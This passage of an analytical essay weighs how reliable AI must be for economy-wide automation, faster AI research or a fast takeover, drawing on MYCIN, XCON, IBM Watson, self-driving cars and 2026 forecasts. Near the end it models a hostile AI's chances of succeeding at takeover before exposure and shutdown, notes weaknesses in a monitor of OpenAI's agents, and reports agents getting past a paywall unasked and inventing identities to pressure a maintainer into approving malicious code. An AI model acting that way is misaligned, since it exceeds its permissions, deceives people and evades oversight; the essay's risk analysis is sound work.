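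A program like MYCIN always gives the same answer when given the same facts, so it would do very well on the Princeton group's measures of consistency. It would do so even though its advice on cholera was dangerous every time. McCarthy expected a doctor to notice what the advice left out, but the experts he asked disagreed about whether MYCIN was safe to sell.

### XCON: dependable, profitable and hard to maintain

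XCON, originally called R1, did enter routine use. It checked orders for computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation, added missing parts and worked out where everything should go in the cabinets. Digital had tried three times to automate this with ordinary programs before it began working with Carnegie Mellon University in 1978. The first version, tested in 1980, had about 750 rules and made so many mistakes that Digital almost cancelled the project three times.

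In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) describe how Digital made XCON dependable. Staff sorted reported problems into categories, such as a wrong part description or a missing rule, and made a named person responsible for fixing each category. Developing XCON into a product took more than 50 person-years. About half the rules staff added improved its work on the original task, and the rest covered new machines or new duties such as laying out cables. By 1986 XCON was configuring over 97% of orders for Digital's VAX-11 computers.

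That 97% is the share of orders XCON handled, rather than its accuracy. Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* put its accuracy at 95% to 98% over 80,000 orders, which implies 1,600 to 4,000 mistakes. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, it still saved Digital $25 million a year. XCON could be profitable with less than 99% accuracy because a mistake usually meant a delay while a customer waited for a missing part. It also made fewer mistakes than the process it replaced, and technical editors still handled harder problems.

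XCON's success brought a growing maintenance burden. Polit, a Digital employee, says in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost. The company's engineers needed about a year, and much help from the university, to learn to maintain XCON themselves. Digital later gave new maintainers a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Within seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. The program still worked well, but it had become so difficult to change that Digital designed a new programming language for its successor.

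Bobrow and colleagues concluded that expert systems suited routine tasks that take an expert an hour or two, and that tasks of more than a few hours usually required too much knowledge. The best general-purpose models reached a 50% time horizon of about an hour only in 2025, four decades later, but AI had become much more general by then. XCON's developers needed years to automate one kind of hour-long job, while a current model can attempt thousands of kinds without hand-written rules.

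### IBM Watson: from a quiz show to cancer care

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two best-known champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The game suited a computer because each clue had a short, agreed answer and a mistake lost only points. Watson also did not have to answer when its confidence was low. The next day, IBM advertised that it was exploring uses in health care, finance, law and academia. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* (Lohr, 2021) reports that the scientist who had led the project was urging caution inside the company.

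Medical records were much harder for Watson to process than quiz clues. Strickland (2019), in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, found that Watson's language software had struggled with medical text in many attempted uses. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told her that AI systems of the time couldn't resolve ambiguities or pick up subtle clues that a doctor would notice. Better marketing would not have fixed this failure of the model.

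The most expensive failure is weaker evidence about the model. In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began building the Oncology Expert Advisor with IBM. The system was meant to analyse patients' records, advise on their care and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). The hospital spent $62.1 million and put the project on hold in late 2016 without using the system in routine care.

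The university's audit examined how the hospital had bought the system, not whether its advice was good. It found that the hospital had skirted procurement rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* reports that the hospital had meanwhile changed its patient-record software and nobody had updated the advisor to work with it, so even a perfect model would have been useless for current patients. The university kept looking for partners to apply this kind of AI to cancer and didn't rule out IBM, according to Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*.

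IBM also sold Watson for Oncology, a separate product developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. IBM's advertising emphasised the vast medical literature that Watson could read. But according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, its treatment recommendations came entirely from what doctors had taught it about particular kinds of patient. In this respect it was closer to MYCIN than to a system that learns from results, and like MYCIN, it needed experts to keep it up to date.

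Hospitals mostly tested Watson by concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched that of local doctors. In a 2018 study at Manipal Hospitals in India, Watson and the doctors agreed on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. A Danish hospital found agreement of only about 33% and dropped the product. Part of the difference may be due to variation in the drugs that hospitals prefer and can afford.

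Concordance doesn't measure whether patients did better. If Watson agrees with doctors in 93% of cases, following its advice can help or harm patients only in the other 7%, and the concordance rate doesn't show who was right in those cases. IBM would have needed trials that compared patients' results with and without Watson.

In 2018 the medical news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from Watson. In one example, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. The error occurred in a test with a hypothetical patient, so it did not injure anyone. According to the documents, the unsafe recommendations resulted from training Watson on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records.

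More than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or reduced their Watson oncology projects by 2018, according to the trade magazine MM+M. IBM's health division had revenue of nearly $1 billion a year but made no profit. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of the division's data and analysis products to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The division also sold medical imaging and insurance software, so the sale is weak evidence about the accuracy of the cancer advice.

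Better language models would have helped Watson read medical records, but they would not have fixed its outdated connection to those records, the lack of clinical trials or a sales campaign that began before the product worked. The case is therefore stronger evidence for slow diffusion than for slow progress in reliability. It also shows that benchmarks can be a poor guide to practical performance, because hospitals could learn almost nothing from Watson's *Jeopardy!* victory about how it would do with cancer.

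### Self-driving cars: a long delay, then a crossing

For self-driving cars, reliability itself was the main obstacle. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle steered itself for 98% of a 2,800-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. No vehicle got further than about seven miles in a 2004 desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A year later, five finished a 132-mile course. Google began its self-driving project, now the company Waymo, in 2009.

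In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Waymo opened its first driverless service to the general public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

How long the delay lasted depends on where we start counting. The 1995 car could follow a road but couldn't have handled a busy junction, so much of the next 25 years went into improving what the cars could do. A better starting point is October 2015, when a blind man rode alone in a Google car through Austin, Texas, on the first public-road trip with nobody able to take over. A public service opened in one area five years later. In February 2026, a little over ten years after the trip, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides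 a week in six US metropolitan areas.

Much of that time went into finding rare failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash. The software kept changing how it classified her and didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Nobody can list all such situations in advance, and a test car may drive for months without encountering a particular one.

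Waymo's reports to California give a rough idea of the pace. In 2015, test drivers had to take over for safety-related reasons 0.8 times per 1,000 miles. The rate fell to 0.2 in 2016 and 0.09 in 2018, a nearly ninefold improvement, or almost one nine, in three years. But most of the gain came in the first year. At the pace from 2016 to 2018, another nine would have taken almost six years. These figures are imprecise because companies decided which takeovers to report and moved their cars to harder streets as the cars improved.

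Showing that a self-driving car is safe also takes an enormous amount of driving. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, which was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

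Less serious crashes happen often enough to compare after fewer miles. Waymo's researchers compare the crashes the company must report to the federal road-safety regulator with police records of crashes involving human-driven cars in the same cities. They adjust the human figures for unreported crashes and for the streets where Waymo drives most, and they count crashes regardless of who caused them. In 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, Waymo's cars had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and about 80% fewer involving any injury.

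Waymo produced this comparison itself, though a version based on 56.7 million miles appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and found a similar reduction. An analysis with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which depend on fault, and also found large reductions. Errors in the estimates of unreported human crashes could change the exact percentages but are unlikely to explain differences this large. The figures cover mostly city streets in places with mild weather, so they don't show how the cars would do on icy rural roads. They also don't show whether Waymo prevents deaths, because at RAND's rate for human drivers we would expect only about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles.

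Self-driving cars that are safe on average can still fail in strange ways. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software after cars in Austin repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and the school district reported further cases after an update. That December, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. Many Waymo cars stopped and sent confirmation requests to remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that cars blocked streets. One unfamiliar situation can stop a whole fleet, whereas individual drivers make different mistakes.

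### What carries over to software agents?

Expert systems and language models differ most in how they improve. MYCIN's builders reused its reasoning program in other fields, but specialists had to supply new rules for each one. Improvements to XCON helped only with Digital's orders. Training a new language model can improve its programming, reading and mathematics together, even if the gains are uneven. The time it took to write down knowledge field by field is therefore a poor guide to how fast agents will improve. Local knowledge still matters, because an agent that understands accounting in general may not know why a particular firm books some payments a month late.

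Only half of McCarthy's definition of brittleness still fits current models well. They are far easier to extend than MYCIN, which answered "unrecognized response" when a doctor named a bacterium missing from its knowledge base. But they still often fail to recognise their own limits, as the poor discrimination scores reported by the Princeton group show. This may make a modern agent harder to supervise than MYCIN, because it will usually produce a plausible answer where MYCIN would have reported that it didn't recognise the input.

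Integrating agents should take less time than integrating Watson did. Agents can read free text, use ordinary software through its screens, and write the code that connects two databases. When a new model replaces an older one, nobody has to rebuild a set of rules from scratch. But each hospital still has to settle permissions and liability. Waymo runs its own cars and answers for their crashes, while a company that buys a general-purpose agent will often have to take responsibility for what the agent does.

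The lesson about rare failures in self-driving cars applies mainly to other work with irreversible consequences. A car at speed has a second or two to avoid a crash and can't undo one. Road tests also have to run in real time, whereas a programming agent can usually retry quickly on a copy of the code. Ten years, counted from the Austin ride, is therefore probably too long an estimate for coding. It could be too short for agents that prescribe drugs, because harm may take months to appear and each hospital may have only a few cases of a rare disease.

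XCON is the closest of these precedents to automated research inside an AI company. Digital built it for its own use, controlled both the software and the work, and had staff who could correct it. XCON went from the start of the project to routine use in about three years, and Digital didn't have to persuade outside customers or wait for a regulator. But Digital also had a parts catalogue and a factory that soon exposed a wrong configuration. An AI company has nothing comparable for judging a research direction, so the precedent fits the coding and routine experiments in *AI 2027* much better than the choice of what to study.

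## How reliable would AI have to be for a fast takeover?

People arguing about AI takeover often treat three requirements as one: replacing workers across the economy, speeding up AI research inside a company, and carrying out a hostile plan while people try to stop it.

To replace workers across the economy, agents would have to do thousands of kinds of work to the standards of customers, insurers and regulators, mostly without anyone checking the results. A payroll agent, for example, couldn't skip employees whose contracts it had trouble interpreting. Most of the evidence for slow diffusion, from banks, hospitals and self-driving cars, concerns this requirement.

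An AI company that wants faster research can use agents that are much less reliable than a fast takeover would require. The agents only have to save researchers more time than their failures waste. A failed experiment usually uses up some computing time, and the company can drop the idea and try another.

An AI carrying out a hostile plan couldn't simply retry after every mistake, because people would respond to what they noticed.

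On the fast-takeover view, AI doesn't have to meet all three requirements at once. In *AI 2027*, agents first speed up research, which then produces a system reliable enough to act against its makers.

### Can unreliable agents speed up research?

Suppose agents try 1,000 small changes to a training method overnight, and 20 of them help. With a quick and accurate test, researchers can keep those 20, and the 98% failure rate wastes only computing time. Even an imperfect test may be good enough. If 5% of the 980 useless changes also pass, 49 of the 69 apparent improvements are false, but a second independent test with the same error rate cuts the 49 to two or three. Experts can then check the remaining changes for any that only exploit flaws in the tests.

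This works only while experiments are cheap, results are measurable and experts have time to supervise. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It points out that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect the choice of ideas. Checking whether an idea was a good choice takes much longer than checking a small change to a training method, and a team that misreads a result may waste months before finding out.

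The work that agents can't speed up also limits the total gain. If a share c of a researcher's work becomes s times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

If half of a researcher's work becomes ten times faster, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would go only twice as fast.

In a July METR note (2026), Thomas Kwa considered what an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output might be worth. AI may need more than twice as much code as a person to perform the same function. Some of the extra code may be for work that nobody would have bothered with before, worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. A commenter on the note said their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

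AI may eventually take over choosing research ideas too. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes beating human experts. But benchmarks give quick, definite results. Models still fell short on the judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported, which no program can mark.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

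METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on this question. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate had been nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

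The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

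METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". If progress has doubled, it did so while people still directed the most important work.

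Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

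The finding is unlikely to be company hype, because Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. Its August risk report said that AI had not yet sped up research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

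A more serious doubt is whether the result extends beyond tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. The assessment is therefore good evidence that research that improves benchmark scores has sped up, but weaker evidence that models are becoming reliable at messy work twice as fast.

### How can progress double while agents fail so often?

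OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the researcher redoes every failed task by hand, the average task takes 2.1 hours of their time, a 1.4-fold speed-up. If they can drop failed tasks for other useful ones, each success takes 1.1 hours of their time, an almost 2.8-fold speed-up. Researchers can often drop failed tasks, but a bank can't drop the customers its agent fails to help.

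*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the overall rate of progress probably takes a larger speed-up than that. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the required speed-up is two to three times for algorithms and four to nine times for labour. Since ideas get harder to find as research accelerates, labour may now have to speed up about ten times.

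At a 46% success rate, a tenfold speed-up would leave only about eight minutes to brief an agent and check its work on each three-hour task. That is hard to believe unless programs do most of the checking. Anthropic's agents may be much better than OpenAI's, or the true labour speed-up may be smaller.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for a smaller one. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, which METR's point about training compute doesn't rule out. Tadepalli uses a model in which algorithmic progress is proportional to

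labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

To triple progress with no extra compute, labour has to become 7.4 times as productive. If compute also triples, labour only has to become three times as productive. In that case, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This would make METR's result easier to reconcile with unreliable agents, but it would also make the acceleration less likely to reinforce itself, because computers cost money and take time to install.

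Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which fits Cotra's estimate, but such reports have a poor record. In April, when an earlier survey suggested a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated the real figure at about 1.55. In May, METR (2026) found that such survey results provided little information about the level of risk. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, which METR thinks has since happened.

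### How the AI Futures Project turns reliability into a date

The AI Futures Project forecasts when companies will reach two milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. During 2026, the group changed both its dates and its methods:

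| Forecast | Main evidence | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January | METR time horizons, with an 80% horizon of three years required | Automated coder in late 2029 |
| April | The same, with one year required | Automated coder in mid-2028 |
| August | Coding productivity, revenue and time horizons | Automated coder in November 2027 |
| November | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

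The January and April forecasts made reliability an explicit input. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained that Kokotajlo had cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. He was judging the model's usefulness, since its measured 80% horizon was only about an hour.

At METR's November rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a threefold change in the requirement moves the date by less than six months. The number of doublings still needed matters more. Agents would need about nine more to get from an 80% horizon of roughly 2.7 to 5.4 hours in November 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours. That would take until the middle or autumn of 2029 at the same rate. Forecasters who use time horizons to get a date in 2027 or 2028 have to assume that the doublings keep getting faster.

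By August, the group itself doubted that it knew which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, as alternative measures. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until an automated coder = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

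Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The date would be May 2029 if today's uplift were 1.2, the top of the range from METR's latest developer study, and autumn 2027 if it were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April.

This method is less sensitive to its starting point than the horizon method, but it depends on the growth rate, which comes partly from staff surveys. Lifland and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the surveys would not distort the trend much, but the bias may grow if people exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic about the tools.

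Uplift also measures how productive people are with AI, but the automated coder has to work without people. An agent could make engineers twenty times faster and still need them to catch one disastrous error a week. The August model therefore assumes that agents are reliable without supervision by the time they provide enough uplift, which is close to the point in dispute.

The three methods gave similar dates in August, but the forecasters' own median dates for an automated coder ranged from Kokotajlo's November 2027 to Lifland's January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

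Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then all changed their minds because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

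Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. One method now keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate and gives a median date of February 2027. That date assumes the speed-up is real, but the low earlier forecast is a reason to doubt METR's estimate. Suppose METR would report a large speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After such a report, a forecaster who started at 4% should put the chance that the speed-up is real at 25%, while one who started at 20% should put it at 67%.

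In most of the futures behind that date, AI also matched the median researcher at choosing experiments, or "research taste", by September 2026. METR's judgement tasks and complaints from OpenAI's researchers suggest that AI's research taste is weaker than that. The group's simpler extrapolations are more cautious, with dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They provide little independent support for one another, because several use Anthropic's data about itself. They make 2027 a serious possibility, but it is "likely", as the group puts it, only if AI's judgement improves about as fast as its coding has.

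### Could an unreliable AI carry out a hostile plan?

Sceptics can argue that a long hostile plan would fail at its first exposed mistake. If a plan has 200 steps that people might notice, and each has a 99% chance of passing unnoticed, the whole plan has a 13% chance of staying hidden. One reply is that later systems will be more reliable. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 82%.

Another reply is that a hostile system, or many of them, could try repeatedly and need only one success. This is too simple if people respond to what they find. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and ends all further attempts with probability d, the chance of eventual success is

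s / (s + d)

The response to early warnings can matter as much as the AI's reliability. Suppose 1% of an AI's takeover attempts succeed, 9% are exposed, and the rest fail unnoticed. If the first exposure leads to a permanent shutdown, the AI's chance of eventually succeeding is at most 10%, however many attempts it makes. If only one exposure in ten leads to a shutdown, that maximum rises to about 53%.

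So far, companies have mostly responded to misbehaving agents with repairs and short pauses, such as OpenAI's two-week halt to training in July. They might react much more strongly to a clearly hostile act. Unreliable systems are more likely to give this kind of warning, because agents that can't tell when they are likely to succeed may act too early. But if AI speeds up research, the period when hostile systems are clumsy enough to expose themselves could be short.

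### Do failures become more random as tasks get longer?

The takeover scenario in *AI 2027* also requires an AI to pursue one unwanted goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in consistent ways or at random. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

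Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one whose errors are entirely inconsistent has an incoherence of 1.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent.

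Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on hard questions was noisy. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Agents can rarely average irreversible actions in this way.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measure gives only limited support for this, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while a model becomes more dependable. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, the model makes fewer random errors and total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10, but incoherence rises from 50%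 to 80%.

The measure also reveals little about goals. A model can give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time without pursuing anything, and a burglar who tries the door one night and the window the next has a single aim. The tasks had clear right answers, so training was unlikely to have rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers do reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 acquires its aims through training that rewards the wrong thing. The experiment is reasonable evidence that 2025 models failed erratically on long tasks, but weak evidence about much more capable systems.

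### When capable agents break their limits

An agent can be dangerous without a hostile goal or a long plan. Bot Mutiny lists two cases from 2026. During a statistics project inside Anthropic, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic said Claude had not reached any individual voter's records. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

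A less capable agent would probably have stopped at the paywall. These agents could not be relied on to respect such an obstacle, and their skill at getting past it made this unreliability more dangerous. Monitoring can catch some of this behaviour, but METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to watch its own agents in July. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

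Faster research makes such failures more frequent even if agents become no less reliable. Suppose one change in 10,000 weakens a safeguard. If agents make 100 changes a day, this happens about once every three months, and reviewers have time to look for it. If they make 10,000 a day, it happens daily. To keep these failures as rare as before, agents would have to become 100 times more reliable, or reviewers would have to catch almost all of the failures. Chan and colleagues report that there is little data on how often errors introduced by AI already escape human review.
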